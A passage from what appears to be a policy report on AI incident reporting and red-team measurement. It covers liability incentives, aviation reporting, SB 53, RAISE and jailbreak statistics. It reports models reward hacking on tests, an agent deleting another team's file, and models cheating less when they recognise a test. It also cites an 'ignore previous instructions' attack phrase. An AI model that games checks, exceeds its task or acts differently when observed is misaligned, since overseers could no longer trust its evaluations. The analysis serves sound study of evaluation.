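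A search effect is also likely when minor cases multiply and severe ones don't. People usually notice severe cases without looking for them, so a search adds relatively few. The slower growth of financial sextortion fits this pattern. So does the ICO's large number of cases that needed no action, although there is no comparable breakdown from before 2018 to confirm it.

This sign is weak when severe cases are rare. Suppose a problem produces an average of three severe cases a year and then doubles. The expected number is now six, but if the cases are independent, there is still about a 15% chance of seeing three or fewer. Better reporting can also raise counts of severe cases. In 2025, NCMEC received over 3,000 reports of sadistic online exploitation, in which groups push children to harm themselves or others. NCMEC attributes this rise of more than 125% largely to better reporting by companies.

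The break-ins during tests have no earlier record of severity to compare with. The worst direct effect that Anthropic identified in its first three incidents was access to a database containing several hundred rows of a company's data. For AI incidents more broadly, Trout and colleagues argue that the upper limit of severity is rising, from a chatbot's invented refund policy in 2022 to wrongful-death lawsuits in 2025. Families sue whether or not a developer searches its records, so searches don't explain those lawsuits. But a growing database can make the upper limit appear to rise even if the typical case hasn't changed, because the worst case in a large collection is usually worse than the worst in a small one.

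A second year of data often helps more than any of these signs. A company might have 30 incidents every year and 90 older ones undiscovered in its records. If it starts searching and finds everything, it will report 120 incidents in the first year and 30 in the second. The first count will look like a crisis, and the drop will look like a 75% improvement, even though 30 incidents happened in both years.

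## How liability and confidentiality affect what is recorded

A company that finds old incidents in its records has to decide whether to tell anyone, and a company that expects to dislike what it finds may decide not to look. Both decisions depend partly on the consequences of reporting. Companies will file fewer reports if reporting leads to lawsuits, and more if the law offers confidentiality or a lighter penalty, even if the number of incidents stays the same.

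### The decision to report

In Dye (2013), in *Voluntary Disclosure and the Duty to Disclose*, firms weigh costs and benefits even when disclosure is compulsory. A simple formula captures the idea. Suppose a company has discovered an incident that it must report by law. On money alone, it will report if

**q × F > L**

where q is the chance that someone discovers the concealment, F is the penalty for it, and L is the expected cost of disclosure in lawsuits and lost reputation. If F is $1 million and q is 0.2, hiding the incident costs $200,000 on average. The company will report if it expects disclosure to cost less than that, and keep quiet if it expects disclosure to cost more.

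Small changes in the law can therefore greatly change a count. If companies discover 100 reportable incidents and L is spread evenly between zero and $1 million, they will report 20. They will report 40 if better inspections raise q to 0.4, if the fine doubles, or if a confidentiality rule halves L for every incident.

The 20 reports are not a random sample either. The missing 80 are the incidents that would have cost the most to disclose, often the ones that did the most damage. But serious damage is hard to hide, so q may also be higher for those incidents, and the reports could either understate or overstate how serious incidents typically are.

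The formula leaves out professional duty. Many engineers and lawyers would report an incident because the law requires it, regardless of what the formula implies. The formula also treats q as fixed, although q depends on how many people know about the incident. If 20 employees know and each independently has a 3% chance of telling someone outside, the chance that at least one does is 46%.

Exposure can also cost a company far more than the fine, because it will face the lawsuits it was trying to avoid, and a jury may be less forgiving of a cover-up than of an accident. If exposure costs m times as much as prompt disclosure would have, on top of the fine, reporting is cheaper when q × (F + mL) > L. With the same fine and a q of 0.2, that means reporting is cheaper when L is below $250,000 if m is 1, and below $500,000 if m is 3. If m is 5 or more, reporting is always cheaper. A company that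 takes this risk seriously will report much more than the simple formula predicts.

Harsher penalties for withholding information can reduce disclosure. Dye (2017), in *Optimal Disclosure When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure*, models a seller who may withhold an estimate of an asset's value. When the damages for withholding it increase, or the seller is more likely to get caught, the seller discloses less often. This is probably because the damages go to buyers, who will pay more for an asset sold without an estimate if they expect compensation. The higher price makes withholding the estimate more profitable. A fine paid to the state doesn't compensate buyers, so the result matters more for private lawsuits than for regulatory fines.

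A regulator can also set lower fines for violations that companies report themselves. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) shows that this saves the cost of detecting those violations and replaces an uncertain penalty with a certain one. A company facing a 20% chance of a $1 million fine should be willing to report the violation and pay slightly under $200,000. Its incentive to avoid the violation hardly changes, but the regulator learns of many more violations, so the official count rises sharply.

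### The decision to test

*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) argues that compulsory disclosure can lead companies to learn less about their own products, and a company can't report a danger it doesn't know about. In the paper's model, a company can pay for a test that shows how much harm its product will cause. It must publish the result if disclosure is compulsory, but publishes only good results if disclosure is voluntary.

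The figures below are invented but follow the model. The product is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and customers buy less of it if they think it is dangerous.

| | Compulsory disclosure | Voluntary disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Profit if a test finds the product safe | $64 million | $64 million |
| Profit if a test finds it dangerous | $16 million | $25 million, by keeping quiet |
| Average profit with a test | $40 million | $44.5 million |
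| Profit without a test | $36 million | $25 million |
| Gain from testing, before its cost | $4 million | $19.5 million |

Under voluntary disclosure, an untested product earns only $25 million because customers know that some companies that report no test results are hiding bad ones. Testing is then more attractive because the company can withhold a bad result and publish a good one to remove that suspicion. A test that costs $10 million is worth buying only if disclosure is voluntary.

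Suppose 20 of 30 companies test under voluntary disclosure, but only six do under compulsory disclosure because the others find testing too expensive. If half the tests find a danger, compulsory disclosure reduces the number of dangers companies know about from ten to three, but raises the number they publish from zero to three. An official count would therefore show more disclosure even though companies knew about fewer risks.

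Polinsky and Shavell conclude that society can be better off under either compulsory or voluntary disclosure. Compulsory disclosure gives customers better information about every product that companies do test. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, is more favourable to compulsion. In that model, voluntary disclosure makes people spend too much on acquiring information, and compulsory disclosure is socially desirable for sellers, a group that includes AI developers. The freedom to keep silent may be needed only for buyers, such as an oil company that surveys land before bidding for it.

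The 2010 argument also depends on customers being unable to tell a company that hasn't tested from one that is hiding a bad result. If everyone knew that every company had tested, the companies with the best results would publish them, those with the next best would follow, and customers would soon take silence as a sign of a bad result. People know that leading AI developers test their models, so these developers gain less from silence than the companies in the 2010 argument do. But outsiders often don't know which tests a developer ran.

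In the model, the disclosure rule makes no difference under strict liability, which makes a company pay for the harm its product causes however careful it was. Customers expect full compensation, so they don't care how dangerous the product is. The company still benefits from testing, because it can set a price that reflects the claims it expects. This reasoning applies less well to AI if a developer could cause more damage than it can pay for. The victims may also not be customers, as when a model breaks into an outside company's systems.

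Under a negligence rule, a company pays damages only if it took too little care. Companies in the model always take enough care and never pay, so compulsory disclosure still discourages testing. In a real case, a test result showing that a developer knew of a danger before release could be the plaintiff's best evidence, which gives the developer another reason not to test. But a court might also find a developer negligent for not testing at all.

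The most direct way to keep compulsory disclosure from discouraging testing is to impose a duty to test. Polinsky and Shavell accept that disclosure would no longer discourage testing if a government could regulate testing perfectly. Actual duties, however, cover only some tests. American rules require bicycle makers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one, and mattress makers to test fire resistance but not the toxicity of the smoke. A law that prescribed certain AI tests would make the results of those tests more complete, but developers would still choose which other red-team tests to run.

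### Protected reporting in aviation

These models don't show how much reporting changes in practice. Aviation has some of the longest experience of offering protection in exchange for information. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others can report safety problems to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which NASA runs for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), NASA removes identifying details from reports before passing on what it learns, and the FAA doesn't use the reports to punish anyone. If the FAA discovers a violation in some other way, it can still record the violation. But it won't fine the person or suspend their certificate if the violation was inadvertent, they reported it to NASA within 10 days, and the FAA hasn't found them in violation during the previous five years. These protections don't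 cover accidents or crimes, and NASA forwards reports of those with the names attached.

Incident reporting can depend on whether people are offered immunity and whether they trust the agency collecting the reports. According to *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980), the FAA collected reports of near misses between aircraft from 1968 to 1971. After about a year it withdrew the immunity it had offered, the number of reports fell sharply, and it eventually abandoned the scheme. The FAA started a new programme in 1975, but most aviation organisations distrusted the agency and opposed the programme. When NASA took over in 1976, the number of reports rose about tenfold.

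Immunity alone can't explain that rise, because the FAA had already offered to waive penalties in 1975. NASA's independence and the support of aviation organisations came at about the same time, so the separate effect of each is unknown. Much of the evidence is also testimony from groups whose members benefited from the immunity. Still, flying is unlikely to have become ten times more dangerous when NASA began receiving the reports.

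Immunity distorted the enforcement figures too. The FAA completed 324 enforcement actions against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, and said that immunity had prevented another 116. Enforcement actions against airlines and their staff fell by 22% even though traffic grew. Someone measuring compliance by enforcement actions would have concluded that it was improving, even though ASRS reports would have made it look suddenly much worse.

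Some reports may also have been defensive. The FAA's administrator complained that at least one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file whenever they might have come close to a violation. One report had originally protected everyone involved in an incident, but in 1979 the FAA limited the waiver to the person who filed. Eisenbraun expected this to produce more reports per incident, since two pilots and a controller would each need their own.

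Reports to the system have since risen from about 3,000 a year to 32,000 by the time of *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System*, a paper on the programme's alerts, and to more than 100,000 in 2023, according to AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’*. The increase may reflect a healthy safety culture, as NASA says, or worsening safety. A newspaper analysis quoted on the Shostack + Friends Blog found that near misses in the database had more than doubled in a decade, but could not establish which explanation was correct. NASA's alerts about hazards rose by 52% between 2020 and 2023, but the pandemic had grounded many flights in 2020, so some of that increase probably reflects more flying.

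Reporting may be most complete when nobody is at fault. For example, few people would blame a pilot for hitting a bird, and *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* cites an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reach the FAA's reporting systems.

In the European Union, Regulation 376/2014 requires pilots, controllers and other aviation workers to report listed safety occurrences within 72 hours. It also generally bars employers from punishing staff because of a report, and governments from prosecuting inadvertent infringements that they learn about only from a report. The protection doesn't cover wilful misconduct or serious disregard of an obvious risk. Because the duty and the protection both took effect in November 2015, a rise in reports after that date isn't evidence that one of them caused it rather than the other.

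American airlines can also reduce their own penalties by disclosing violations, but only if they do so before the FAA finds out. AviationPros' *A Twist on Advisory Circular 00-58* says that Southwest tried to disclose violations involving its Boeing 737s but didn't qualify because whistleblowers within the FAA had already raised them. A condition like this encourages companies to report early, since they can't know whether someone else is about to report the same violation.

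### Environmental audits

The US Environmental Protection Agency's Audit Policy similarly allows a company to avoid the punitive part of a fine if it finds a violation through its own checks, discloses it within 21 days and corrects it. The company may still have to pay back whatever it saved by breaking the rule.

Jodi Short and Michael Toffel's *Coerced Confessions* (2008) compared facilities' disclosures under this policy with their history of inspections and enforcement. Facilities were more likely to disclose violations if regulators had recently taken action against them, and if they were immune from prosecution for what they disclosed. This fits the reporting formula, because enforcement increases the expected penalty for staying silent and immunity reduces the legal risk of disclosing.

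The study is observational, and inspectors may visit the worst plants most often. Those plants would then have more violations to disclose for reasons unrelated to the inspections. Either way, the distribution of self-reported violations would partly reflect where inspectors had been.

### Lawyers and written records

Liability also affects what people write down. For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed more than 60 people, including lawyers, insurers and investigators who respond to cyberattacks. After a breach, a company's lawyers often direct the technical investigation in the hope that legal privilege will keep the findings away from plaintiffs. To protect privilege, some lawyers restrict who at the company can see the findings, tell investigators to leave out recommendations, or ask for no written report.

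The lawyers have reason to worry, because in 2020 a federal court ordered Capital One to give plaintiffs an outside firm's report on its 2019 data breach. The interviews suggest that incident databases will be weakest on causes, though they can't establish how often lawyers suppress written findings. A breach may be counted while its cause is left blank, and a growing share of "unknown" causes could reflect legal caution rather than harder investigations.

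AI agents could worsen this conflict. In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) recommend that security incident reports include details such as an agent's memory and tool use, and note that incident reports may help assess liability. A full record would help both engineers and plaintiffs find the step at which an agent went wrong.

Automatic logs are harder for lawyers to influence, because software writes them before anyone expects a dispute. The EU's AI Act requires companies to keep certain logs for at least six months. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that this may be too short for attacks that develop slowly, since a company could lawfully delete the evidence before it knows an incident has occurred.

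### Penalties and whistleblowers in SB 53 and RAISE

California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, including for failing to report a critical safety incident. New York's RAISE Act allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. If a first violation had a 20% chance of being discovered, the expected fine under either law would be at most $200,000, which is very little to a leading AI developer.

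Most incidents that meet these laws' definitions involve a death or an injury, and a lawsuit over a death can easily cost more than $1 million. Under the simple formula, a developer facing such a lawsuit is better off not reporting, even if it is certain to be caught. Developers may well report anyway, but more out of duty or fear of a scandal than fear of the fine. In California, the fine applies only to developers with revenue above $500 million a year, although smaller developers of frontier models have the same duty to report.

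The contents of an incident report add to the legal risk of filing it. California's form must ask why the incident qualifies, so a developer whose loss of control over a model injured someone must, in effect, say so in writing. The state can't release the report under its public-records law, but that exemption alone doesn't prevent a court from ordering the developer to produce its own copy. SB 53 gives developers no immunity in return for reporting.

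ASRS is weak evidence of how developers will respond to this duty, because its protection excludes accidents, while most of SB 53's definition requires harm. It is a better guide to what might happen if California extended its law to near misses. In that case, the aviation experience suggests that the number of reports would depend heavily on whether developers trusted the office that received them.

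Whistleblowers make it riskier for developers to conceal incidents. SB 53 protects employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who was eligible. "Illusion" is too strong for some cases, because California's general whistleblower law already protects employees who report violations of the law. It would probably protect an engineer outside the safety team who revealed an illegally concealed incident. It is less likely to protect the same engineer for revealing a dangerous breakout that the developer has no duty to report, since there may be no violation.

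RAISE has no whistleblower section, but New York's general law protects any employee who reports what they reasonably believe is a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if it isn't illegal. A New York engineer may therefore have more protection than one in California who does the same job. If this brought more incidents to light in New York, it wouldn't show that models there were behaving worse.

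### Confidentiality and publication

SB 53 exempts three kinds of document from public-records requests: incident reports, developers' assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, and reports from protected employees. This secrecy should make developers more willing to be frank. It also weakens the argument that compulsory disclosure discourages testing, because customers can't react to a bad result that only the state sees.

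Other regulators have made the same trade-off. FAA's *Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP)* (2003) protects from public disclosure the safety information that the agency receives through a voluntary airline programme. Security is a further reason to keep AI incident reports confidential, since a detailed account of how an agent broke into a system could help someone repeat it. The experts whom Pustozerova and colleagues consulted also warned that reports could leak and that attackers might target the reporting system.

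Suppose there are 100 incidents a year, and companies report 30 of them if reports are public but 60 if reports are confidential. Confidentiality makes the official count more complete, but nobody outside the government can examine the reports to check whether officials classified the incidents correctly or counted one of them twice.

Publication can also lead to discoveries that a confidential report would not. If OpenAI had told only the California office about the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic would have had less reason to search its own test records. Confidentiality also gives developers less reason to prevent incidents, because they face less public criticism.

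ASRS compromises by publishing reports without names, which allowed a newspaper to analyse the near misses they described. Anonymity is easier to preserve among many thousands of pilots than among a handful of frontier developers. A report that an unnamed company's newest model had escaped during a cybersecurity test in July might be enough to identify the company. Delaying publication would help, but probably not if the incident had already been in the news.

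In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) proposes that states exchange confidential reports through an existing platform for financial regulators. Officials could then recognise when a developer had reported the same incident in several states, though the public still couldn't.

In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, Dixon and Frase (2024) found that voluntary reporting in American healthcare missed incidents and produced data that researchers couldn't compare. They recommend combining mandatory reports from companies with voluntary reports and reports from the public. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* suggests that learning from incidents and punishing those responsible may require separate systems because they call for different rules.

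California could, for example, publish reports of serious harm and run a confidential channel for near misses, with protection for those who use it. Statisticians would have to keep the two series apart because the same event could appear in both. A developer might report a breakout as a near miss, then learn that someone had been hurt and report it again as serious harm. With the names removed from the first report, nobody could be sure that the two reports described the same event.

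## What published red-team findings measure

Most incidents happen whether or not anyone is looking for them, but a red-team finding exists only because a tester tried to produce one. The number of findings therefore depends on how hard the testers tried as well as on the model. A law that leads developers to test more will tend to produce more findings even if their models stay the same.

Suppose each attempt to get past a model's safeguards succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of at least one success in k attempts is then

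**1 − (1 − p)^k**

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, 10 attempts produce at least one success about 10% of the time, and 100 attempts about 63%. A developer that raised its testers' quota from 10 attempts to 100 would find a successful attack about six times as often, even if the model had not changed.

Differences in the number of attempts have distorted published research. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, re-examined a comparison of two jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting a model to answer requests it should refuse. On Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat, one technique worked for 89% of harmful requests and the other for 31%. But the original researchers had generated 392 responses to each request with the first technique and picked the most promising, and only one with the second. Even if a single attempt has just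 a 1% chance of success, 392 attempts produce at least one success 98% of the time.

Chouldechova and colleagues then tried repeating requests with no special technique. They gave Llama 2 7B Chat 160 requests from another study, 50 times each, at a setting that makes its answers more random. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as harmful. The earlier study had reported 31% with one answer per request, and 88% for the best of its 17 jailbreaks, which also got about 50 tries. The two teams scored answers differently, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but much of that jailbreak's apparent success may have come from the number of tries.

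Real attempts are not independent. A tester learns from failures and makes better attempts later, but 50 rewordings of an idea that the model reliably resists may all fail. The developer may also notice the attack and block the account.

Requests also differ in how likely a model is to answer them, so the average success rate for a single attempt doesn't determine how many requests will succeed after repeated attempts. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer 20% of the time on average. If every request has a 20% chance of succeeding on each attempt, 10 attempts will succeed for 89% of requests. If the model always answers a fifth of the requests and never answers the rest, even 1,000 attempts will succeed for only 20% of them.

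The results of a public contest in November 2026 departed far from the formula. According to *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a site where the AI security startup Gray Swan publishes its test results, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models, or about 1,260 messages per person, and 2.8% of the messages broke a model's safeguards. If each message had an independent 2.8% chance, anyone who sent 25 would have had a better than even chance of at least one success, but only 26% of entrants succeeded. Some probably sent very few messages, and many messages must have belonged to the same long conversation. Skill probably also matters a great deal, since the successful entrants averaged 133 breaks each. A developer's findings would therefore be very different if it hired ten of the successful entrants rather than ten of the others.

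### What a comparison has to hold fixed

Two red-team results give a valid comparison of two models, or of one model before and after a law, only if the rest of the test was the same.

| Condition | How a difference can change the result |
|---|---|
| Model version and safeguards | Testers of a public product may face filters that testers of the bare model don't |
| Tools | A model with web access can look up the answer to a hacking exercise |
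| Tester skill | About a quarter of the entrants achieved all the breaks in the November contest |
| Attempts | At p = 0.01, ten times as many attempts give about six times the chance of a finding |
| Time | Testers with a month can study a safeguard, while those with two days may have to reuse known attacks |
| Scoring | A lenient scorer counts vague or useless answers as successes |
| Definition of a finding | One team may count any forbidden answer, and another only those that would help a real attacker |

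Two teams that use the same scorer, often another language model, can still get rates that aren't comparable, because the scorer may make different errors on different models. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks on models A and B both truly succeed half the time, and the scorer judges 80% of each model's answers correctly, but the measured rates are 46% for A and 60% for B. This happens if the scorer correctly counts 76% of the successful attacks on A and wrongly counts 16% of the failed ones (0.5 × 0.76 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.46), while for B it correctly counts 90% and wrongly counts 30%. In practice, one research team noticed that its scorers often mistook a safe type of answer from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one but rarely made that mistake with other models.

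Some published findings aren't evidence of danger. The 160 "harmful" requests include one for tips on using adult dating apps. Ten others concern political activities, and Chouldechova and colleagues thought answering only one of them would clearly break OpenAI's policy. The earlier study had reported a success rate of over 80% in the political category as a failure of OpenAI's safeguards.

*New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) describes a proposal from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to grade jailbreaks by how much capability they unlock, how widely they work and how easy they are to use. Developers may soon be able to use these grades as a common way to separate serious findings from trivial ones. If developers then published only the findings above a certain grade, their totals would drop for reasons unrelated to safety.

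The choice of denominator can matter as much as the definition. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) collects several estimates of how often models cheat on hacking exercises, for example by finding the solution online. The US standards agency NIST found cheating in 0.3% of its logs from Cybench, a widely used set of exercises, and another study found it in 3.4% of successful runs. Kouremetis's own audit of 22 models on 23 tasks found cheating in 37.1% of successful runs. Only NIST's denominator includes failed runs, and the models and tasks also differed, so the roughly hundredfold difference between the lowest and highest figures may not mean that cheating has increased.

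Another approach is to measure effort directly. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak a model reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. In July 2026 the research organisation tested four models under identical conditions. It jailbroke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each, but not Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. A price is easier to interpret than a success rate from an unknown number of attempts, but it still depends on the testers' skill, and testers with more money might have jailbroken the other two models.

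### What developers must publish or submit

California's SB 53 requires every developer of a frontier model to publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified model. Most of what the report must contain is basic facts, such as the release date and supported languages, according to the text of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). Developers with revenue above $500 million a year must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. They can include all this in a system card, the document on a model's abilities and risks that leading developers usually publish at release.

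The law doesn't require developers to report the number of attempts, the testers' skill or the scoring method. A developer could summarise its results as "our testers found no serious weakness" without saying whether they made ten attempts or ten million. Materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk are prohibited, so claiming thorough testing after ten attempts could violate the law, but omitting the number probably wouldn't. Developers may also redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details if they describe and justify the redaction as far as they safely can.

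Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using their models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. These summaries are confidential, so some results will never appear in a public count of findings.

New York's RAISE Act will impose a similar duty. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a developer must put a transparency report on its website before or when it deploys a frontier model. Companies that only build on other developers' models are exempt. The act borrows heavily from California's SB 53. Its statement of legislative intent, as posted on the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* page, matches SB 53's almost word for word. One system card will probably satisfy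 most of both laws, so an analyst shouldn't count a card that cites both as two disclosures.

The European Union asks for more detail about testing. Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of the most powerful models to evaluate them for systemic risks. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, regulators will presume that companies following the Code of Practice comply with the Act. Under the code, a company submits a model report before release and updates it as risks change. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* on artificialintelligenceact.eu says the report should cover the company's risk analysis, the model's behaviour and any external evaluations. Because companies send these reports to the regulator, outsiders may know that a test took place without learning the result.

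The code also requires at least state-of-the-art methods for drawing out what a model can do, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). These methods must match the capabilities of the people who might misuse the model, and may involve extra computing time, tools or fine-tuning.

Requiring state-of-the-art testing is sensible for safety, but it makes results harder to compare over time because the techniques keep improving. If better techniques raise the chance that a single attempt succeeds from 1% to 3%, the chance of a finding in 10 independent attempts rises from 10% to 26% for the same model. A company that follows the code faithfully could appear to release less secure models each year unless it also repeats its older tests.

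### Anthropic's system cards before and after SB 53

Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, about three months before SB 53 took effect, and Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, about a month after. The earlier model's system card already gave some information about effort. According to the Future of Life Institute's table, Anthropic reported flexible limits on how much text the model could generate in cyber tests. It also reported "pass@5" results for some tests on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, meaning the model passed if at least one of five attempts succeeded.

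The later card included an unfavourable result, at least for safety. Kouremetis reports that Anthropic described Cybench as "saturated", with pass rates near 100%, so the exercises had become too easy to show whether the next model was a better hacker. But the card did not report how many passes involved cheating. That could matter a lot, because in Kouremetis's tests the average pass rate fell from 41.5% to 26.1% when cheating was excluded, and some models' scores were inflated as much as fivefold. Cheating makes a model look like a better hacker than it is, although stealing the answer from the test's own files is also a worrying ability.

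These details concern different tests, so they don't show whether Anthropic disclosed more or less once SB 53 applied. Even a clear difference between the two cards couldn't be attributed to SB 53, because the EU's duties for general-purpose models began before Anthropic published either card, and a more capable model needs different tests regardless of the law.

The major developers were also publishing their safety frameworks voluntarily before the law, as an industry practice, according to SB 53's findings. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, July 2025) compared a draft of the EU code with what leading companies were already doing or had promised to do. A developer that had published very little would be a better test of the law, because any new disclosure would be easier to see and harder to attribute to existing practice.

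### How a duty could change testing

The case that disclosure laws will increase testing is strongest in Europe, where the code of practice requires testing. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, companies must have independent outsiders evaluate their models unless they can't find a qualified evaluator or the model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies. California's SB 53 requires large developers to disclose only how much outsiders were involved, and they can answer "not at all." Testing might still increase in California if developers found that answer embarrassing to publish.

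A reporting duty could also make testing narrower. SB 53 requires developers to summarise results concerning catastrophic risks, so a company with a fixed budget might move staff away from problems such as manipulation or flattery. Suppose its testers make 5,000 attempts a year to get help with weapons, of which 1% succeed, and 5,000 to make the model manipulate users, of which 5% succeed. They record 50 + 250 = 300 successes. If the company moves to 9,000 weapons attempts and 1,000 manipulation attempts, the total falls to 90 + 50 = 140, although the model is no safer.

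That example is conjecture, and so is most of the debate about how reporting duties will affect testing. *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2502120009*, a submission about the draft EU code listed in the German parliament's lobbying register, predicted that reports every six months would divert safety researchers to redundant paperwork. Paperwork does take time, but an opponent of the requirement made this prediction before anyone could observe the effect. The previous section also gave theoretical reasons to think that compulsory disclosure could discourage some tests.

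Developers might also choose tests to fit a legal category. The EU's exemption for similarly safe models depends partly on comparable benchmark scores, which gives a company a reason to prefer benchmarks on which its new model scores much like the old one. SB 53 lets large developers define the thresholds at which a capability could pose a catastrophic risk, so they influence which results look alarming. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe this approach as trusting companies to design their own practices while giving government the power to verify their claims, and conclude that California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation. The rules create clear incentives, but it is not yet known whether developers have responded to them.

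### Gray Swan's tracker

Outside testers can avoid many of these problems by running the same tests on every model. Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker on December 1, 2026, with 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. Because Gray Swan writes the tests and publishes every result, a developer can't raise its score by choosing an easier test or leaving out a bad result. Gray Swan also keeps the questions private so that developers can't train on them.

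*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports results from a benchmark for reward hacking, in which an AI agent passes a task's checks by cheating. The benchmark has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Both models took the same test, so differences in testing effort can't explain a gap that large.

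Smaller gaps between models are less certain. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gemini 4 Neon's 8.0% is just outside that range but has its own margin of error, so their order could easily reverse in a repeat test. The benchmark also averages different kinds of misconduct. In one run, an agent told to free up storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using, which could do more damage in a real company than tampering with a test score.

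Even with a fixed protocol, a headline figure depends on the number of attempts. The tracker's benchmark on indirect prompt injection tests whether an agent follows malicious instructions hidden in material it reads, such as a web page. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, puts the chance that at least one of 15 different attacks succeeds at 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL and 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Faisal instead says the Nvidia model was successfully attacked in 94.3% of 15 attempts, which sounds as if nearly every attack worked. If the attacks were independent, a success rate of about 17% per attack would produce the 94.3% figure.

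The gap between the two models also depends on the number of attacks. With 15 attacks, the Nvidia model is 41 times as likely as the Google model to break. On the same assumption of independence, it is about 110 times as likely to break under a single attack, and with enough attacks both models would almost certainly break. A claim that one model is "41 times safer" therefore means little without the number of attacks.

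The tests also have to change as attacks do. Gray Swan's co-founder Zico Kolter told TechCrunch that attackers could once simply tell a model to ignore its previous instructions, but now write long, sophisticated passages that look like legitimate context. The tracker already lists results for version 2.0 of its prompt-injection benchmark. A model's scores on two versions of the benchmark would differ partly because the attacks are different.

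Tests of dangerous abilities become less useful for the opposite reason, because the models get too good at them. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra beat the most difficult simulated network that the UK's AI Security Institute had built. A harder replacement would help judge the next models, but its scores wouldn't be directly comparable with the old ones.

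Gray Swan pays for its public evaluations itself and has a written conflict-of-interest policy, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. Publishing the results for each model makes favouritism easier to notice. Outsiders will find it harder to check whether each question measures danger if the questions are kept private. Chouldechova and colleagues found the question about dating apps because it was on a public list.

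### Models that recognise a test

A fixed protocol can't ensure that a model behaves the same way in a test as it does in ordinary use. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude models a task with a tempting way to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs. When the researcher added a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%.

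The author calls the work very tentative because it took only a couple of days. The added line may also have worked partly as a hint to behave well. Kouremetis found that stern warnings against cheating on hacking tasks cut the cheating rate across 22 models from 33.0% to 8.5%, a drop of similar size. Four models, however, cheated more under some of the warnings.

If models behave better when they recognise a test, scores can improve without any change in their behaviour in actual use. Suppose a model cheats in 7% of runs that it recognises as tests and 34% of runs that it does not. If it recognises half the tests, its measured cheating rate is 20.5%. If its successor recognises 90% of them and otherwise behaves identically, the rate falls to 9.7%. A regulator who saw only the scores would think the developer had cut cheating by more than half.

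Better scoring wouldn't fix this. The AI Security Institute uses an automated monitor to look for cheating, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because the monitor may miss cases. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) uses a more reliable method, building shortcuts into coding tasks so that software can detect when a model takes one. But a planted shortcut may be easier for a model to recognise as a test. The sharp drop in Fable 5.2's cheating occurred in a task of roughly this kind.

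Independent testers can also get different results for the same models. Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 had the same rate, 4.1%, on Gray Swan's reward-hacking benchmark. On an unfinished benchmark that peralice helps run, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30%. Fable 5.2 also exploited an accidental flaw in an ordinary coding task, and the author's impression was that it lies, overclaims and takes advantage of weak scoring about as often as Opus 5.5. A developer could truthfully report either a tie or a threefold improvement, depending on which benchmark it put in its system card.

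## How compute thresholds change what developers disclose

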